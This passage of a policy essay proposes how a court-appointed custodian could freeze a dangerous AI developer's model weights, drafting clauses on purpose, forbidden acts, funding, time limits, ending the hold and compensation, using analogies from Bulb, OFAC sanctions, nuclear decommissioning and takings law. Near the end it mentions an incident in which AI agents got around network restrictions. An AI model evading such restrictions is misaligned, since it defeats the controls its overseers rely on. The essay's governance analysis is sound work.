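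The government recovered most of the money. Octopus Energy's *UK Government reaps £1.5bn profit from Octopus-Bulb deal* (2024) reports that the company had paid more than £3 billion by September 30, 2024, and that the government made a large profit, mainly because energy prices fell. The department's top official was more cautious in a letter reported by Utility Week. He put the recovery at more than 99 percent, with about £6.1 million outstanding, and said the final figure would not be known until the administration ended in 2025. The administration continued after the sale because, as a UK Parliament committee explained, Octopus still had to repay the government and the administrators had to settle Bulb's remaining debts.

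Bulb's customers kept paying their bills throughout, and the business still had value to a buyer. A frozen AI developer would have less income, and the custodian would be required to refuse buyers. But the duty to make the order unnecessary is worth copying, since neither a conservator nor a receiver has a duty worded that way.

### Property blocked under sanctions

The US Treasury's Office of Foreign Assets Control (OFAC) can "block" property, including intangible assets, that belongs to people under sanctions. OFAC explains that blocking freezes property without seizing it, so the owner keeps title but cannot exercise the rights of ownership without permission. Anyone holding the property, such as a bank, must report it within ten business days and may not transfer it, release it or otherwise deal in it.

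OFAC can allow exceptions through licenses. A general license covers everyone who meets its conditions, and a specific license covers one applicant. Blocking lasts until OFAC licenses a release or lifts the sanctions, with no fixed end date. The owner can ask OFAC to reconsider.

Blocking works better for bank deposits, which can sit in an account earning interest, than for assets that need upkeep. Under OFAC's *Hostages and Wrongful Detention Sanctions Regulations* (2023), the owners or operators of blocked physical property must pay for its upkeep, but they may not use blocked funds to do so without authorization. An AI developer under the same rules might be unable to pay the guards at its data center. OFAC may also have blocked physical property sold and put the proceeds in a blocked account.

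The regulations also void any forbidden transfer, but voiding the transfer of a file, unlike reversing a bank payment, does not recover the copies.

### Closed nuclear reactors

The owner of a closed US nuclear power plant can put off dismantling it while the radioactivity decays. The Nuclear Regulatory Commission's *Backgrounder on Decommissioning Nuclear Power Plants* calls this option SAFSTOR. The owner maintains and monitors the plant but gives up the authority to run the reactor or load fuel into it. Decommissioning must finish within 60 years of shutdown, unless public health and safety require more time. The license ends once a final survey shows that the site is fit for release.

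The owner of a nuclear plant pays to decommission it, and has to arrange the money before the plant first operates, through a trust fund, a parent company's guarantee or something similar. The owner then reports on the fund every two years. Decommissioning a reactor generally costs $300 million to $400 million.

Unlike a reactor, model weights do not become less dangerous with each year in storage, although the world may become better prepared for them. They are probably more comparable to spent nuclear fuel. Several plants completed decommissioning in the 1990s with nowhere to send their fuel, because the federal government had not built its planned permanent repository. Their owners had to keep guarding the fuel on small licensed sites.

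A closure can also be reversed. The Palisades plant in Michigan was due to be dismantled, but in August 2025 it became the first US plant to return from decommissioning to operating status, according to World Nuclear News' *Palisades re-enters operational status*. An official quoted in Nuclear News' *RIC session addresses reactor restarts* (2026) said approval took just over two years from the first discussions. Workers began loading fuel only in August 2026, according to the American Nuclear Society's *Fuel loading process begins at Palisades*.

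### A draft mandate: purpose and grounds

The clauses below illustrate what Congress might write. They assume that a court appoints the custodian and that a separate agency, the supervisor, licenses exceptions.

> **Purpose.** The custodian shall keep the developer's model weights, hardware, records and staff together and secure, and shall prevent anyone from using them to develop more capable AI. It shall work to make its appointment unnecessary. It has no duty to restore the developer's profits or sell the developer's assets.

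The clause uses "shall" because "may" in the Recovery Act led to years of litigation over what a conservator must do. The duty to make the appointment unnecessary comes from the British energy law. The clause's last sentence stops owners from demanding that the business carry on and creditors from demanding a sale.

The weakness of an order only to hold assets is that success is hard to see. A receiver can point to the money it has raised, but a custodian who holds an AI laboratory for a year has done well if nothing happens, and an outsider might not be able to tell whether the custodian was careful or idle.

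> **Grounds.** The court may appoint a custodian if the supervisor proves that the developer's models or research pose a grave and specific danger to the public, and that an order to the existing managers has failed or would clearly fail. The order must describe the danger. In an emergency, the supervisor may take control for 14 days before a hearing.

This would reach a solvent developer, which the existing grounds may not. It also makes the custodian a last resort, since ordering the managers to stop takes far fewer resources. The description of the danger later helps the court decide whether to end the custody.

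The evidence may be poor when the decision is most urgent, as METR's uncertain findings about Anthropic suggest. A judge who requires strong proof might act too late, but a weak standard of proof would let an administration seize a company it was quarreling with. The stricter standard seems better, because the government could still use ordinary stop orders against dangers it cannot yet prove.

### What the custodian may and may not do

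> **Forbidden acts.** The custodian shall not train or alter a model, or allow anyone else to do so. It shall not sell, lend, license or pledge model weights, training code or unpublished research to anyone, including a government agency. It shall make no copies of the weights except two sealed backups. The only exceptions are those listed under permitted acts, even if an asset loses value.

The list is specific because the owners of Franklin Savings could not hold the RTC to general goals such as maintaining the value of assets. The sentence about falling value is meant to prevent a sale like Versilia's. Government agencies are on the list because they may want the models as much as any rival does. Two backups protect against a fire or a damaged disk without giving thieves many more targets.

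Creditors would have good reason to object to the ban on sales. If weights lose most of their value within months, a two-year hold could wipe out the asset that was supposed to repay them. Because the public benefits from the hold, that loss supports a claim for compensation, but it does not make a sale any safer.

> **Permitted acts.** The custodian may guard and inspect the assets, pay staff, and offer retention bonuses. With a license from the supervisor, it may keep serving customers with models released before its appointment, and may repair those models. It shall give approved researchers access for safety tests. They may alter a copy of a model inside a secure site, and the custodian shall then delete that copy. Every other use of the models requires a license.

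This follows OFAC's approach, in which everything is forbidden unless a rule or license allows it. A general license could cover routine repairs, while a hospital that depended on one model might need a specific license to keep using it. The custodian has to admit safety researchers, because if nobody studies the models during the hold, there will be little evidence about when it can end.

These exceptions could defeat the rule, because repairs and safety research can both end up improving the models, and a custodian that depends on customer income has a reason to ask for more repairs. Having a separate supervisor decide on the licenses reduces that temptation but doesn't remove it. Congress could choose a stricter version with no customer service, but the hold would then cost more and do more harm to the people who relied on the models.

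### Who pays, and who checks

> **Funding.** Before training a model above a set size, a developer shall put enough money in trust to pay for two years of custody. The custodian shall spend the trust money first, then income from licensed services, then Treasury advances up to a limit set by Congress. The Treasury shall recover its advances before other creditors, and may not attach conditions to them that govern how the custodian uses the models.

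The trust is based on the reactor funds, and the Treasury's priority resembles the terms of the Bulb loan. The ban on conditions is a response to ministers setting Bulb's buying policy.

For the invented developer in the earlier cash example, two years of staff, overheads and a modest amount of computing for safety research would cost about $15 billion, roughly forty times the cost of decommissioning a reactor. That sum would not cover most of the rented chips, so the custodian would probably have to stop renting them.

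Few companies could set aside $15 billion, so the rule might protect the largest developers from competition. Allowing a guarantee or insurance instead of cash would help somewhat. But the first developer to need a custodian may well have trained its models before the law existed. There would then be no trust, and the Treasury would pay from the start.

> **Time limit and review.** The appointment ends after one year unless the court renews it. Each renewal lasts at most one year, and the whole appointment may not exceed five years. Every three months the custodian shall report to the court on the location and use of every known copy of the weights, the cost of custody, staff departures, and safety test results. The developer, its creditors and its staff may apply to the court at any time.

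Yearly renewal requires the government to justify continuing the hold, so the owners don't have to justify ending it. The right to return to court comes from the Versilia order and would prevent a repeat of the Franklin case, where the owners could not challenge the switch from conservator to receiver.

If the order has a fixed limit, the developer could cooperate as little as possible and wait for it to expire, so the law cannot simply require everything to be handed back on the last day. Much of the evidence needed for a review would be too sensitive to publish, because details of how a model works could help rivals or thieves. A judge could hear it in private with a technical adviser, but the owners' experts might not be allowed to see all the evidence against their clients.

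### Three ways for the hold to end

| Ending | What triggers it | What happens |
|---|---|---|
| Release | Tests show that the danger described in the order no longer exists, or the court refuses a renewal because the government has not proved its case | The owners get the company back, but need separate approval to restart the work that caused the danger |
| Restructuring | The money will run out within six months, or five years pass and the danger remains | A new company takes over the customers, staff and safe assets, and a public archive buys the dangerous weights and keeps them in storage |
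| Destruction | After a hearing, the court finds that keeping the weights is more dangerous than deleting them | The custodian waits 90 days for appeals, deletes the weights and keeps the records needed as evidence |

Release is the hardest of the three to do well. As Palisades shows, permission to restart a plant does not immediately get it working. An AI developer might get its weights back after two years and find them obsolete, with many of its researchers gone. Requiring separate approval to restart would add to the delay, but without that requirement, a court's finding that one model was safe could reopen the whole research program.

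Restructuring lets the court act before the custodian runs out of money and has to sell. To some extent, this only moves an endless hold from a company to an archive, but guarding a few storage drives costs far less than keeping a company idle, and the staff and customers would be free to do other work.

Nobody can prove that no other copy exists, so the court might destroy the only one available to safety researchers while a thief kept another. The 90-day wait could also be too long if the vault were under attack. But if the law did not provide for destruction, officials in a crisis might delete the weights anyway, with no hearing and no duty to keep the records.

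### Would the government have to pay the owners?

The government has usually avoided paying Fifth Amendment compensation when it seizes a bank. A leading case is the Federal Circuit's *California Housing Securities, Inc. v. United States* (1992).

The case concerned Saratoga Savings and Loan, a California institution with federal deposit insurance. The Office of Thrift Supervision appointed the RTC as its conservator on November 8, 1989, and the RTC took possession of the offices the next day. The RTC became receiver the following May and liquidated most of the institution eight days later. Saratoga's sole shareholder, California Housing Securities, sued for compensation. It relied on a 1982 Supreme Court decision that a permanent physical occupation is always a taking, however small it is and however much the public benefits. That decision involved a New York landlord who had to let a cable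 television company install equipment on her building.

The Federal Circuit reasoned that the 1982 rule protects owners who have a "historically rooted expectation of compensation", and that this expectation rests on the right to keep others out, one of the most important rights of ownership. But Saratoga had accepted federal insurance, along with rules that let the government take possession if the institution was badly run, so it had no right to keep the government out in those circumstances. California required its savings institutions to have the insurance, but the court still considered Saratoga's choice voluntary because nobody had made it enter the business.

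The Claims Court later used the same reasoning against the owners of a seized bank, according to the Federal Circuit's opinion in *Golden Pacific Bancorp v. United States*.

AI developers have made no such bargain. They have no federal insurance, and they started their businesses when no law allowed the government to take them over for dangerous research. They are more like Pewee Coal, whose mine the government seized and operated in 1943 to avert a strike. The US Supreme Court held in 1951 that this was a taking. The Federal Circuit distinguished the case because the power to seize coal mines had appeared suddenly, after Pewee was already producing coal.

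Congress could try to create a bargain like Saratoga's. It could offer developers a benefit, such as a cap on accident liability, if they agreed in advance to accept a custodian on stated grounds. This would probably work best for companies founded after the law passed, because an existing developer could say that it had to accept the terms or abandon a business it had already built.

In Saratoga, the shareholder claimed only a physical taking, so the court did not decide whether the seizure was also a regulatory taking. For regulatory takings claims, courts usually look at the economic harm to the owner, the owner's reasonable expectations and the nature of the government's action. An AI developer could claim both a physical and a regulatory taking.

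The government's best precedent for a freeze may be *United States v. Central Eureka Mining Co.* (1958), a case about gold mines. In October 1942, the War Production Board ordered nonessential gold mines to close, to free equipment and workers for the war. The owners could do only the minimum work needed to keep the mines safe and accessible, as the Court of Claims' *Central Eureka Mining Co. v. United States* (1956) describes. This was very close to a hold-only order. The owners wanted compensation for the lost right to mine, but the US Supreme Court ruled against them, noting that the government had not occupied, used or taken possession of the mines.

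The coal and gold cases suggest that the government would be safer from claims if it ordered the managers to stop work but left them in charge. A custodian would take possession of the assets, which may be what makes the government liable to pay. But the gold case arose from a wartime shortage, and a court might be less favorable to the government in peacetime.

How much a court would award is very uncertain. Pewee recovered only the operating losses caused by the government's running of the mine, mainly higher wages. A frozen developer would lose the use of its whole business, which is worth much more. If a court valued that use at 5 percent a year for a company worth $1 trillion, two years would cost $100 billion, nearly as much as keeping all the invented developer's staff and chips for the same period. The 5 percent rate is only an assumption, but a possible bill of this size is a reason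 for Congress to settle the question in advance.

> **Compensation.** Owners may seek fair compensation in the Court of Federal Claims. A claim does not delay the appointment. The court shall not count profits that the developer could have earned only through work that was already unlawful.

The last sentence keeps the public from paying developers for research they had no right to do. It also lets the government pay less compensation by banning the research before appointing a custodian. Courts would have to decide whether the earlier ban was itself a taking, and Congress cannot remove a constitutional right to compensation by statute.

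### Would the custodian ever finish?

A hold-only custodian has no duty to restore the company or sell its assets, so its work has no natural end. It may also have reasons to prolong the hold. If it charges by the hour, as insolvency firms often do, a longer hold brings in more money. If it releases a model that then causes harm, people will blame it, but few will notice what is lost by holding the model for another year.

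The duty to make the appointment unnecessary would only partly help, because it is so general that a court would find it hard to enforce. Yearly renewal would help more, but a judge deciding on release would fear blame just as the custodian does, so renewals could become routine. Running out of money would certainly end the hold, but at a time unrelated to safety.

A better safeguard would be to give the custodian a different task to finish. The appointment order could list questions about the danger that researchers can test, with a deadline for each answer. After an incident like the one at OpenAI in the summer of 2026, for example, the court could ask whether the agents still get around network restrictions once engineers have closed the routes they used. The company could have its models back if the agents no longer do so, but if they still do by the deadline, the court could restructure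 the company without the models. The custodian would get a fixed fee, with part of it held back until the tests were complete, and would have no vote on the result.

This works if the danger lies in particular models, but not if the government actually fears more capable systems that nobody has built, because testing the stored models cannot show that their successors would be safe. The UN panel said much the same about the OpenAI incident. A custodian appointed because of that fear would have to wait for Congress to decide what the whole industry may build, as FHFA has waited for Congress to settle the future of Fannie Mae and Freddie Mac. Only the five-year limit would then end the hold, and the dangerous weights would go into the archive with the question still unanswered.
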